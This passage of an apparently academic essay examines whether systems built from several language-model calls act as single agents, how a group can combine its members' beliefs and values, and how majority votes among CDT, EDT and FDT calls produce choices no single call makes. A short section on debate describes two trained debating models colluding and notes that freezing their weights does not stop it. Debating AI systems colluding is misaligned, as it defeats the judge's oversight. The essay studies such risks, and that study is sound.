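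To see why the second condition matters, suppose a model call takes one box when its prompt describes a 99% accurate predictor and both boxes when the accuracy is 50%, but the simple model records both prompts as "Newcomb's problem". If 90% of the prompts describe the accurate predictor, the decision-maker in the simple model one-boxes 90% of the time. If that share falls to 10%, so does its rate of one-boxing. It appears to have changed its policy, although the call responds to each prompt as before. The proof also needs the simple model to include every input that the parts use. The formal conditions omit this requirement, and the result can fail without it.

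### Frozen weights

The proposition seems to apply to language models. Because the weights are fixed, a call's policy (its probability of each output given each prompt) is fixed too. If the script is also fixed, the whole system has a fixed policy, and it is not a non-trivial agent provided that the simple model includes all the text its calls receive. But the same reasoning applies to a single call. Kenton and colleagues had already concluded that a trained and frozen policy is generally not an agent, just as a thermostat isn't one, because it doesn't adapt when somebody rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat's designers would have adapted, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, and so is the training process that produces a policy.

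This conclusion looks too strong for language models. A call that stops one-boxing when its prompt says the predictor has become unreliable is behaving as we would expect an agent to. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed, and they note that ordinary language is an easy way to inform them. A prompt can inform a call in the same way. Whether the call counts as an agent depends on how we treat the prompt. If the prompt is an input in the causal model, the call is a fixed function of it. If we leave the prompt out and treat it only as the means by which the call learns about the predictor, the call's choice responds directly to the predictor's accuracy, and the call can be a non-trivial agent. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. An experimenter who compares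 a system with its calls should therefore treat prompts the same way for both, because otherwise the system might seem more of an agent only because of how the experimenter drew the diagram.

Differences can remain even then, because a system and its calls may get information about different changes. A call whose prompt still describes a 99% accurate predictor will keep one-boxing after the predictor gets worse, while a system with a worker that looks up the predictor's recent record may switch. Similarly, the purchasing system can use its ledger to adapt to a supplier's behaviour even though the model's weights are frozen, while the worker calls, which never receive the ledger, follow the same policy throughout.

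Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like Proposition 16 to make debate between AI systems safer. In debate, two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, and the method may fail if they collude. Ruling out a collective agent would give some assurance that they don't. But this assurance is weak for frozen models. If training had taught two models to collude, they would keep doing so after their weights were frozen, and the pair would still count as at most a trivial agent under the proposition. The analysis therefore also needs to cover the debaters' training.

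### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the field lacks a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as a company made up of departments. He compares this to the study of conflict before game theory, when partial insights were scattered across military strategy, gambling and board games. He wants a theory that treats groups and their members as the same type of object, which rules out one in which agents vote and the result is a "contract". The theory should also be expressive enough to describe real situations, such as a group gaining agency at its members' expense, and its objects should have something like beliefs and goals. Kulveit hopes such a theory could eventually define what it means for a whole to treat its parts kindly, and help with AI systems whose training has given them conflicting aims, such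 as being helpful and harmless.

Jørgensen and colleagues' framework meets the first requirement, because the group and its members are both $(R,U)$-agents. It meets the third mostly for goals, since a best-response agent has an explicit utility function but no explicit beliefs. The second requirement is harder to meet. For example, a company may want its employees to be more loyal, and they may resist. A model of this has to include both the company and its employees and let them act on each other, but an abstraction replaces the employees with the company.

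A review posted below Kulveit's article offers a toy model of "collective intent". Two players can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a coin. If both flip, each choice makes sense individually, since a player might want to match the other and believe that the other will foresee anything except a coin flip. But no shared goal makes two coin flips the single best joint plan, because the expected utility of flipping is an average over the four possible results, and choosing the best of those directly is at least as good. The players therefore have individual intent but no collective intent.

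Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, meet Kulveit's first requirement in a different way. They define an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what it expects and what it favours. To combine agents, they raise each member's distribution to a power that reflects its weight, multiply the results, and rescale the product to sum to one, so the group is also a probability distribution. An agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, and a member gains if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. All members can gain when there are three or more outcomes, but two members who disagree can never both gain when there are only two, as in a yes-or-no decision. However, the theory allows any agent to be split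 into any number of distinct subagents, so finding such a split is not evidence that a real system has those parts.

Kulveit favors active inference as a lead. This theory describes agents as acting to make their predictions come true, so that goals and beliefs are the same kind of thing. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) reports an exact match between a group of such agents and a single system doing inference, but only when the members are specially designed. Simple changes to the members or their interactions break the match. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) models a school of fish as one agent that estimates the direction in which the water gets darker.

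### What remains to be done for language models

Jørgensen and colleagues propose asking whether any given network of language-model agents acts like one agent and, if so, what it seems to want. The agents might coordinate through messages, shared memory or a common environment. Existing tests of how goal-directed a single model is could complement this analysis. But they ran no experiments on language models, and their formal models describe equilibria, so they don't capture how agents behave while still learning or when their strategies cycle.

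*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses information theory to test groups of language models for patterns that exist only in the group as a whole. Such patterns also occur in very simple systems, and the paper warns against treating them as evidence of sophisticated cognition. A group could show them without pursuing any goal. To test for a goal, researchers would need to change what the group's actions lead to, tell the calls about the change, and check whether a single utility function predicts the group's new choices.

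Applying the test would also require choosing a rationality relation. One option, best response, holds everyone else's policy fixed, but other assumptions are also reasonable when agents are copies of one another or can read each other's code. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example of two agents with a shared utility function that form a collective agent under one notion of rationality but not under another. The first open problem they list is how different decision theories affect whether a collective agent forms.

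## Whether a group's beliefs and values can be combined into rational choice

A best-response agent, as Jørgensen and colleagues define it, has a utility function. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume that an agent has one set of probabilities and one set of values, but the calls in a system may have several of each. A script can average probabilities and utilities, though not yes-or-no judgments. Combining probabilities and utilities is fairly easy when the calls agree on the probabilities, but the group faces a new dilemma when they disagree about both the probabilities and the utilities.

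### When the members agree on the probabilities

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved the basic theorem for groups whose members assign the same probabilities to everything. It assumes that each member maximises expected utility, that the group does so too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The last assumption is a weak form of the Pareto principle, which tells a group to respect its members' unanimous preferences. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

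$$U_{\text{group}}(x)=\sum_i w_i\,U_i(x)+c$$

To see why, we can describe each option by a list of its expected utilities, one for each member. By the Pareto assumption, two options with the same list are worth the same to the group, so the group's utility depends only on the list. A fair coin toss between two options is worth halfway between them, both to each member and to the group. For other odds, its worth is the average of the two options weighted by those odds. A function of the list that averages this way for all such mixtures is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

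The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying all of one call's utilities by ten changes none of that call's choices but gives it ten times the influence on the sum. A developer therefore has to choose a common scale, for example by setting every call's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Harsanyi took the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, and *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) reviews the long dispute about that claim. A developer can use the formula in a purchasing system without settling the dispute, because the weights only need to reflect what the company wants.

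The assumption of shared probabilities is more restrictive. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to achieve them.

### Two calls that agree for opposite reasons

Suppose a company is choosing between a long contract with a new supplier and a one-year extension of its present contract. Under the new contract, the company will grow if demand for its products is strong (state S) and stay small otherwise. Call 1 has a role prompt that favours growth, and it predicts strong demand. Call 2 has a role prompt that favours staying small, and it predicts weak demand. Both calls assign the extension a value of 0.1.

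| | Probability of S | Value of growth | Value of staying small | Expected value of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Call 2 | 0.1 | −1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For call 2, the expected value of signing is $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.8$. Both calls recommend signing. But if the group averages their beliefs and their values, signing has an expected value of 0, so the group prefers the extension.

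Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, an outside funder could build a bridge from a poor country to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens consider their way of life backward, and they hope and expect that the bridge will end it. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that their agreement gives the funder no reason to build it, because the two groups want it for opposite reasons.

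In the contract case, the averages seem to give the better answer if the two calls' utilities are comparable. Whatever the demand, signing gives one call +1 and the other −1, a total of 0, while the extension gives a total of 0.2. Signing has positive expected utility for both calls only because each assigns a higher probability to the level of demand that benefits it.

### Why no compromise works

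To follow the calls' shared preference and still maximise expected utility, the group would have to side with one of them. Suppose there were an option with the opposite results to signing, so that the company grows if demand is weak and stays small if demand is strong. Each call assigns this option an expected utility of −0.8, so both prefer signing. A group that agrees must either think strong demand more likely than not and prefer growth, like call 1, or think it less likely than not and prefer staying small, like call 2.

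In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, under which the group copies one member's probabilities, can meet four conditions: the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, its values depend only on its members' values, it adopts any belief its members all share, and it never chooses an option when all its members prefer another.

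Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. His result also applies to a single group with fixed opinions, whereas List and Pettit's theorem about yes-or-no judgments needs a rule that copes with every possible combination of them. For two members, Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, uses these conditions:

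- The members have different probabilities.
- Neither member's utility function is a rescaled version of the other's, even with the sign reversed.
- Both members and the group maximise expected utility, and each of them values an outcome equally in every state.
- The group ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including options that nobody will ever offer it.

If the group also follows every unanimous strict preference, it must have exactly the beliefs and values of one member. A stronger Pareto condition says that if one member strictly prefers an option and the other is indifferent, the group must prefer it too. Under this condition no group preference works, because even a group that copies one member will sometimes be indifferent when the other member isn't. With more members, the theorems require more diversity. For example, a third call whose values are the average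 of the other two may leave room for a compromise.

Harsanyi's formula explains the impossibility. The Pareto condition still forces the group's expected utility for an option to be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Let the weights be $a$ and $b$. For the two calls, an outcome $x$ then contributes

$$0.9a\,U_1(x)+0.1b\,U_2(x) \quad\text{if it occurs in S,}$$

$$0.1a\,U_1(x)+0.9b\,U_2(x) \quad\text{if it occurs otherwise.}$$

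With equal weights, the group's preferences mostly reflect call 1's values when demand is strong and call 2's when demand is weak, so the group prefers growth in one state and staying small in the other. A single utility function requires the ratio of the weight on call 1's values to the weight on call 2's to be the same in both states. But that ratio is $9a/b$ in S and $a/9b$ otherwise, so $a$ or $b$ has to be zero.

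The theorem applies even to the simplest multi-call systems, such as a script that counts votes on the options, because the script follows every unanimous preference. If two calls differ in both beliefs and values, as here, and the script is used on a wide enough range of options, the system's choices will not fit any single set of probabilities and utilities, except possibly that of one of the calls. Each call can therefore satisfy expected utility theory while the system does not. The theorem doesn't show that the system will go wrong in any particular choice, since any one choice between two options fits some beliefs and values.

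The problem also arises outside causal decision theory. Most of these theorems are set in the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, which counts as causal. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, studies its main rival, which evidential decision theory usually relies on. In that framework, a proposition's value is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. Broome proves Harsanyi's theorem in this framework too, though only under stringent assumptions. The proof again implies that coherent group preferences can respect unanimity only if everyone assigns the same probability to every event.

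### What a group can give up

According to Mongin, most writers would keep expected utility and drop the Pareto condition. The group can then respect its members' values when it judges outcomes, but form its own view of how likely those outcomes are. This means overruling members who all want the same thing. Gilboa and colleagues cite a 1968 example in which Howard Raiffa described experts who all prefer one option although their averaged beliefs and values favour another, and Raiffa trusted the averages. Overruling a unanimous electorate is a serious matter, but a developer who overrules two model calls wrongs nobody unless the calls' preferences matter for their own sake.

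Broome's concern about this approach is that people's preferences about outcomes also depend on their beliefs. How much someone values a swim with friends depends on how likely she thinks she is to get a cramp, and how bad she thinks a cramp would be depends on how likely she thinks it is to make her drown. In the evidential framework, no proposition has a value that is free of such beliefs, so the group cannot adopt its members' values without their beliefs. Broome allows that complete descriptions of a possible world might serve as outcomes, but no prompt could contain one. If a developer uses a call to rate the value of growth, the rating will already reflect predictions about what growth would bring.

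A milder remedy is to restrict the Pareto condition. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to options whose relevant events have the same probability for every member. They prove that the group's probabilities must then be a weighted combination of the members' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted combination of theirs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, require instead that some shared belief could justify the preference for every member. The contract fails this test because call 1 prefers signing only if the probability of strong demand is above 0.55, and call 2 only if it is below 0.45. Under restrictions like these, a vote on the options doesn't give the group enough information, because it has to know what its members believe as well as what they prefer.

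The group can also let one member decide. This is consistent with expected utility theory and satisfies the weaker Pareto conditions, but the other members' values then have no effect on the group's choices.

Finally, the group can give up part of expected utility theory. Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if the group may value the same outcome differently in different states, as the weighted sum for the two calls does. But then its beliefs can no longer be inferred from its choices. If we double the probability of one state, halve all the utilities in that state, and rescale the other states' probabilities and utilities to match, we predict the same choices. CDT and EDT both need definite probabilities, so it would be hard to say that such a group follows either. Further conditions can make the probabilities unique again, but Mongin finds that versions of the impossibility then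 return.

A group can also hold several probability functions at once. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), the group's set contains only weighted averages of its members' probabilities. Such a group needs an additional rule for choosing when different options are best under different functions. Holding several functions also doesn't always avoid impossibility results if the group keeps the full Pareto condition. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) report in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that impossibility theorems reappear when members have different attitudes to uncertainty that a single probability function can't represent.

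### Combining beliefs before or after learning

Averaging beliefs and values causes problems when the group learns something, even though it seems a sensible compromise. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) adapts an example from Gilboa and colleagues in which two gentlemen consider fighting a duel. There are three possibilities: gentleman 1 is stronger and would win, gentleman 2 is stronger and would win, or they are equally strong but gentleman 2 would win because he has a better weapon. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. They then learn that gentleman 2 does not have a better weapon.

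| | Utility if 1 wins, if 2 wins | Probabilities before | Value of duel before | Probabilities after | Value of duel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 1, −5 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06, 0 | 0.67 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0, 1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| Group with averaged beliefs | 0.5, −2 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | −0.19 |
| Group with geometric beliefs | 0.5, −2 | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.01 |

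The group's averaged probabilities for the two remaining states start at 0.50 and 0.10. Updating these by Bayes' rule gives 0.83 and 0.17, which would make the duel worth 0.08, slightly better than not fighting. But if the gentlemen update first and the group then averages their beliefs, it gets 0.72 and 0.28 and rejects the duel. The group's decision therefore depends on whether it averages before or after updating. The results differ because gentleman 2 had put 70% on the excluded state, so his opinion about the other two had little effect on the original average. Once that state is ruled out, his opinion counts as much as gentleman 1's.

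A geometric mean avoids this. The group multiplies its members' probabilities for each state, after raising each to a power $v_i$ that reflects that member's weight, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$P_{\text{group}}(s)\;\propto\;\prod_i P_i(s)^{v_i}, \qquad \sum_i v_i=1$$

Learning that a state is impossible doesn't change the ratios between a member's probabilities for the remaining states. The group's ratios depend only on the members' ratios, so they don't change either.

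Dietrich proves that this is essentially the only solution. Suppose a group maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same fact, changes its preferences continuously as its members' preferences change, and respects unanimous indifference at least when its members share all their beliefs. Then it must combine values by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric mean. The theorem requires at least three states, including at least one that every member considers possible. Such a group can be fully rational without a dictator, although it still overrules spurious unanimity. In the contract case, the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 gives each state a probability of 0.5, so the group again prefers the extension.

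The updating condition has some independent support. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) argue in *Groupthink* that a group that violates Bayes' rule, like an individual who does, can accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Dietrich adds that someone could manipulate a group's decision by delaying information. A multi-call system would have this weakness if its script averaged the workers' probabilities sometimes before a new document arrived and sometimes afterwards.

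Geometric pooling has its own problem, which is that its results depend on how finely somebody divides up the possibilities. Suppose two calls each think there is a 50% chance that an offer is sound. The first puts 49% on a bad price and 1% on an unreliable supplier, and the second puts 1% and 49% on them. The geometric mean for each fault is 0.07 before rescaling, so the group's probability that the offer is sound is

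$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.07+0.07}\approx 0.78$$

If the script had listed only "sound" and "not sound", the answer would have been 50%, which is what simple averaging gives with either list. Dietrich replies that people also revise their own probabilities when someone describes the possibilities in more detail, so no method is stable in practice. The 78% is reasonable if the first call has seen the supplier's audit and the second has seen a price comparison, since each has nearly ruled out one fault, but it is far too high if both are guessing.

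### Pooling information and pooling preferences

The right way to combine probabilities thus depends on where they came from. Mongin gives the example of an urn in which one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without telling each other the result. An observer then asks each for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both answer 10%, every kind of average is 10%. But the observer can infer from their answers that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

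Restricting the Pareto condition to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on doesn't solve this problem, because the two people do agree. Pivato and Tchouante call this "complementary ignorance": members agree only because each lacks the other's information. The remedy is to share the information. If the two people hear each other's answers, each can work out what the other drew, and both will revise their probability to 100%.

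In a multi-call system, developers can often share evidence between calls simply by changing the prompts. Suppose call 1 expected strong demand because it had read the sales figures, and call 2 expected weak demand because it had read a market forecast. A developer can put both documents in both prompts before asking for probabilities. If the calls use the same model and their prompts otherwise match, their answers should then differ only by chance, and the developer can estimate a common probability from repeated samples. Harsanyi's theorem now applies, and only the values remain to be combined. However, longer prompts cost more, and they undo some of the division of labour that was the reason for using several calls. The calls could also exchange summaries of their evidence, but a probability alone is a poor summary, as the urn example shows.

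This treatment doesn't remove differences in values. Suppose both calls now assign strong demand a probability of 0.5. Each expects 0 from signing and prefers the extension, so the spurious agreement is gone. But if they agree on 0.8 instead, call 1 expects 0.6 from signing and call 2 expects −0.6. More documents won't help, because their role prompts give them different goals. The developer has to either decide how much each role should count or give both calls the company's goals and let the roles differ only in what they investigate.

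Role prompts can also change a call's stated probabilities without giving it new information. A call told to play devil's advocate may report a higher risk than the same model would in a neutral role. Averaging its number with the others would treat the role as evidence. A developer can check for this effect by giving the same documents to calls with different roles and comparing their probabilities.

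Pivato and Tchouante argue that combining beliefs and combining values are separate problems, the first about evidence and the second about ethics, and that one theorem shouldn't settle both. This separation suits a multi-call system, whose developer could have a script add up values with fixed weights and a single call estimate the probabilities from all the evidence.

Many systems instead let an orchestrator call decide alone. This is a dictatorship, and it makes the system's choices only as coherent as a single call's. The orchestrator can still learn from the workers' reports, as the observer learns from the two people at the urn, so its probabilities need not match any worker's, but it chooses according to its own values.

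## Whether a system can follow a decision theory that no call follows

Calls with the same values can still choose differently, because they may disagree about which evidence should bear on a choice. The aggregation rule then settles a dispute in decision theory, whether or not the developer thought about it. The examples in the next few pages are invented, and each call in them follows its own view consistently. They show what an aggregation rule can produce, but not how often real systems produce it.

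### A new act from an old principle

In Newcomb's problem, let the opaque box hold $M$ dollars when it is full, and let the clear box hold $T$ dollars. Evidential reasoning favours one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above

$$p^*=\frac{M+T}{2M}$$

With the usual million, this is barely more than one half. If the opaque box can hold only 2,000 dollars and the clear one holds 1,000, the break-even accuracy is 75%, and calls could reasonably disagree about whether a predictor is that good. Suppose three calls agree that the system should take one box if and only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

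| | Is the predictor right more than 75% of the time? | Is the choice evidence of the prediction? | Should such evidence guide the choice? | How many boxes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | yes | no | yes | two |
| Call 2 | no | yes | yes | two |
| Call 3 | yes | yes | no | two |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | two |

Call 1 thinks it already knows its own leanings, so its final choice will give it no further evidence about the prediction. Call 2 estimates the predictor's accuracy at 70%, based on a different record of its results. Call 3 holds, like any causal decision theorist, that evidence about a settled prediction is irrelevant. All three recommend taking two boxes, but a script that derives the answer from the majority view on each premise takes one.

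Two of the three calls already accept the decision theory behind the system's act, even though none of them chooses that act. Calls 1 and 2 are evidentialists who take both boxes because of what they believe about the predictor and about themselves. A developer could check this by putting the majority's answers to the two factual questions into every prompt. Calls 1 and 2 should then switch to one box, and even a direct vote on the act would favor one-boxing.

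Different theories can also recommend the same act. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidentialists. Many agreed, after discussion, that their reasoning also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. To find out which theory a system follows, we therefore need to test it on problems where the theories disagree, using calls that agree about the facts.

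### Three theories and a majority vote

In the second construction, one call follows CDT, one follows the standard version of EDT, and one follows FDT. The calls have the same information and the same utilities, and a script takes a majority vote on what to do. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem with a million at stake, the EDT and FDT calls outvote the CDT call, so the system takes one box.

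The smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both the love of smoking and the cancer, divides them differently. In the version with numbers in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. The evidential values are

$$EU(\text{smoke})=0.8\times(-9)+0.2\times 1=-7$$

$$EU(\text{abstain})=0.2\times(-10)+0.8\times 0=-2$$

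so the EDT call votes to abstain. For the CDT call, the probability of cancer is some number $c$ whatever the agent does. Smoking is then worth $1-10c$ and abstaining $-10c$, so smoking is better by exactly 1. The FDT call also votes to smoke.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, as MacDermott and colleagues define it, the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing the million there. Suppose the million is in view. The CDT and EDT calls take both boxes, since 1,001,000 is more than 1,000,000. The FDT call instead evaluates what follows if its procedure gives a certain output on seeing a full box. With a 99% accurate predictor, and assuming that the call would take both boxes if it saw an empty one, the method of Yudkowsky and Soares gives

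$$EU(\text{one box})=0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}000=990{,}010$$

$$EU(\text{both})=0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times 1{,}000=11{,}000$$

The FDT call votes to leave the thousand, and loses.

| | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, million in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT call | smoke | both boxes | both boxes |
| EDT call | abstain | one box | both boxes |
| FDT call | smoke | one box | one box |
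| System | smoke | one box | both boxes |

Each call loses exactly one vote, so the system's choices match none of the three theories.

The system's results are respectable by the test that *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) proposes, which compares, in a thought experiment, how well the users of each theory do on average. If the predictor forecasts the system's answer as accurately as it would forecast a single agent's, the system earns far more in Newcomb's problem than the CDT call would alone, and it gets the pleasure of smoking that the EDT call would give up. It does worse than the FDT call only in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, so by this test a developer would do best to use the FDT call alone.

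Greene also explains why this doesn't settle what is rational. If the experiment varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always brings a thousand more. One-boxing in both versions looks better only if the experiment varies the agent's theory. A developer chooses a system's decision procedure, possibly before any predictor has examined it, so the experiment that varies the theory is more relevant to the developer than to a call that is already running.

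### Is the pattern a fourth theory?

The result depends heavily on what the EDT call does, and evidentialists disagree about that. Some accept the "tickle defence", Ellery Eells's argument that EDT permits smoking because a noticeable craving (the tickle) already gives the agent all the evidence that smoking could provide. An evidentialist who accepts this defence for smoking but not for Newcomb's problem will make exactly the same choices as the system, which are to smoke, to take one box, and to take both boxes when the million is in view.

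Eells and Richard Jeffrey also applied the defence to Newcomb's problem, where it makes EDT recommend taking both boxes. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains that the defence assumes that whatever allows the predictor to forecast a rational agent must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. Critics point out gaps in the argument, such as whether the relevant beliefs are those at the start or the end of deliberation. Brian Skyrms showed that the agreement between EDT and causal decision theory isn't robust even on Eells's and Jeffrey's own assumptions. Huttegger proposes a different model of deliberation, in which the two theories conflict only if the agent expects not to be fully effective.

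Another version of EDT departs from the standard one in the transparent problem. In the formal framework of *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), EDT abstains from smoking but takes one box even when the agent can see both boxes' contents. The vote then has a different result for nearly every version:

| Version of the EDT call | Its choices (smoking, Newcomb, transparent) | The system's choices | Who else chooses like the system |
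|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | abstain, one, both | smoke, one, both | no call |
| Tickle defence for smoking only | smoke, one, both | smoke, one, both | the EDT call |
| Tickle defence for Newcomb's problem too | smoke, both, both | smoke, both, both | the CDT and EDT calls |
| One-boxes in the transparent version | abstain, one, one | smoke, one, one | the FDT call |

Only the standard version produces a system that disagrees with every call. Even then, a critic could say that the system follows EDT with the tickle defence for smoking, which somebody might hold even though none of these calls does.

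A fourth problem separates the two. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent whose house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether she has them, sends a letter asking for $1,000. The letter comes only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying doesn't remove any termites. EDT recommends paying, because payment would be a sure sign that the house is fine. Self-knowledge doesn't weaken that evidence, so the tickle defence doesn't change the recommendation. The system refuses by two votes to one, so EDT with the tickle defence can't account for all four of its choices.

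They do fit another simple rule, which is to follow FDT except when the agent knows for certain what each option will bring, and in that case to take the option with the best outcome. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* calls this exception "Guaranteed Payoffs" and treats it as a requirement on any plausible theory. Its main example is an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill her painfully, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A nearly infallible predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right one. FDT recommends the left box because, if her decision procedure chose it, there would almost certainly be no bomb. The CDT and EDT calls would outvote the FDT call here too.

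This rule fails when the agent is only almost certain. Suppose she seems to glimpse the million through frosted glass, and such a glimpse is a million times more likely if the money is there than if it isn't. For the EDT call, the evidence from one-boxing is then worth only about $99, less than the sure $1,000, so it takes both boxes. The CDT call does too, and so does the system. The rule still recommends one box, because she isn't completely certain. It may be possible to patch the rule again, but the vote is already a shorter and more accurate description of what the system does.

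The vote can also make one of the system's choices undermine another. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor in the ordinary Newcomb's problem threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays 100,000. The EDT call votes to pay. It expects to take one box and get 990,000 if the box stays closed, but to take both if it sees the contents, and taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty. The CDT call refuses because it would take both boxes either way. The FDT call refuses because it would leave the thousand even if it saw the million. So the system refuses, looks, and takes both boxes. If the predictor foresees this, the system gets 11,000 on average, instead of the 890,000 it could expect by paying.

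Here the FDT call is mistaken about its situation, because it will lose the later vote. If its prompt described how the script combines the answers, it would vote to pay, and the system would keep the box closed. Whether the system is incoherent thus depends partly on whether its calls answer as if each were deciding alone.

### Voting on principles

A script can also ask the calls to vote on principles of choice and then apply whatever the majority accepts. Suppose the questions are whether forecasts of the agent's choice should count although the choice cannot change them, whether the agent should ignore correlations like the lesion's, and whether it should keep to the plan that was best before it looked into the boxes. FDT, roughly, answers yes to all three. In this variation on the second construction, each call rejects a different principle:

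| | Forecasts count? | Ignore the lesion? | Keep to the earlier plan? | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call X | yes | yes | no | smoke | one box | both boxes |
| Call Y | yes | no | yes | abstain | one box | one box |
| Call Z | no | yes | yes | smoke | both boxes | both boxes |
| System, from majority principles | yes | yes | yes | smoke | one box | one box |

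The system follows FDT, although every call rejects it. This case has the same structure as the pay case, in which three workers each rejected a different reason for the sacrifice. The calls don't disagree about the facts, so sharing information would not remove the difference. If the calls voted directly on the acts, the result would be a different system, which would take both boxes in the transparent version and therefore behave like call X throughout.

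The example shows that a system can, in principle, have a recognisable decision theory that none of its calls has. It is a stronger case than the vote on acts, because a single theory explains the system's choices and would predict new ones. However, three answers are only a sketch of FDT, and the system still needs to work out which events depend on its own procedure.

### What the predictor predicts

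So far the predictor has forecast the system's final answer, but it might instead base its forecast on running a single call. In the first construction, every call takes two boxes, so this predictor would leave the opaque box empty, and the premise-based system would take only that box and get nothing. If the predictor ran the whole script, it would foresee one-boxing and the system would get $2,000. The question about accuracy in the first construction must therefore be about forecasts of the whole system, and a good record of predicting single calls doesn't answer it.

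Suppose each randomly sampled call one-boxes with probability 0.6, and a script takes the majority of 101 calls, so the system one-boxes about 98% of the time. A predictor that samples one call will be right about 60% of the time, and one that reruns the whole system will be right about 96% of the time. But a rerun draws new samples, so for anyone who already knows the 98% figure, the system's actual answer gives no further evidence of what the rerun produced. This is the tickle defence again, with the known frequency as the tickle. On that defence, EDT recommends taking both boxes.

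The answer would still be evidence for someone who didn't know the frequency, because it would help show what kind of system this is. It would be evidence for someone who did know the frequency only if the predictor had something more, such as access to the random numbers the software will use. An experimenter who tells a system that its predictor is 99% accurate should therefore also say how the predictor works and what the system knows about its own habits.

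FDT has a related difficulty. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that a predictor might know only that the agent is Scottish and that Scots tend to one-box, without running anything like the agent's procedure. On the most natural reading, FDT would then treat the connection as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. A predictor of model calls might similarly look up the model's name in a table of past answers.

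The *Critique* also argues that there is no fact about which procedure a physical process carries out. Its example is a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign where ours prints none, and none where ours prints one. It runs the same procedure as ours if the sign means "positive" in that country, and a different one if it means "negative". This is also a practical problem for a multi-call system, because the same event is one run of a script and 101 runs of a call. A predictor that samples one call has copied the calls' procedure but not the system's, and FDT gives no definite advice until somebody decides whether the call or the system is making the choice.

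### Votes that rarely matter

With 101 calls, one vote changes the result only if the other hundred split evenly. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the probability of an even split is about 8%. If each one-boxes with probability 0.7, it is about 1 in 77,000. For a call that follows CDT, voting for both boxes still has the higher expected payoff, but in the second case the difference is only 1,000 dollars times that probability, or just over a cent. Almost any other consideration in the prompt, such as sounding cooperative, could outweigh it.

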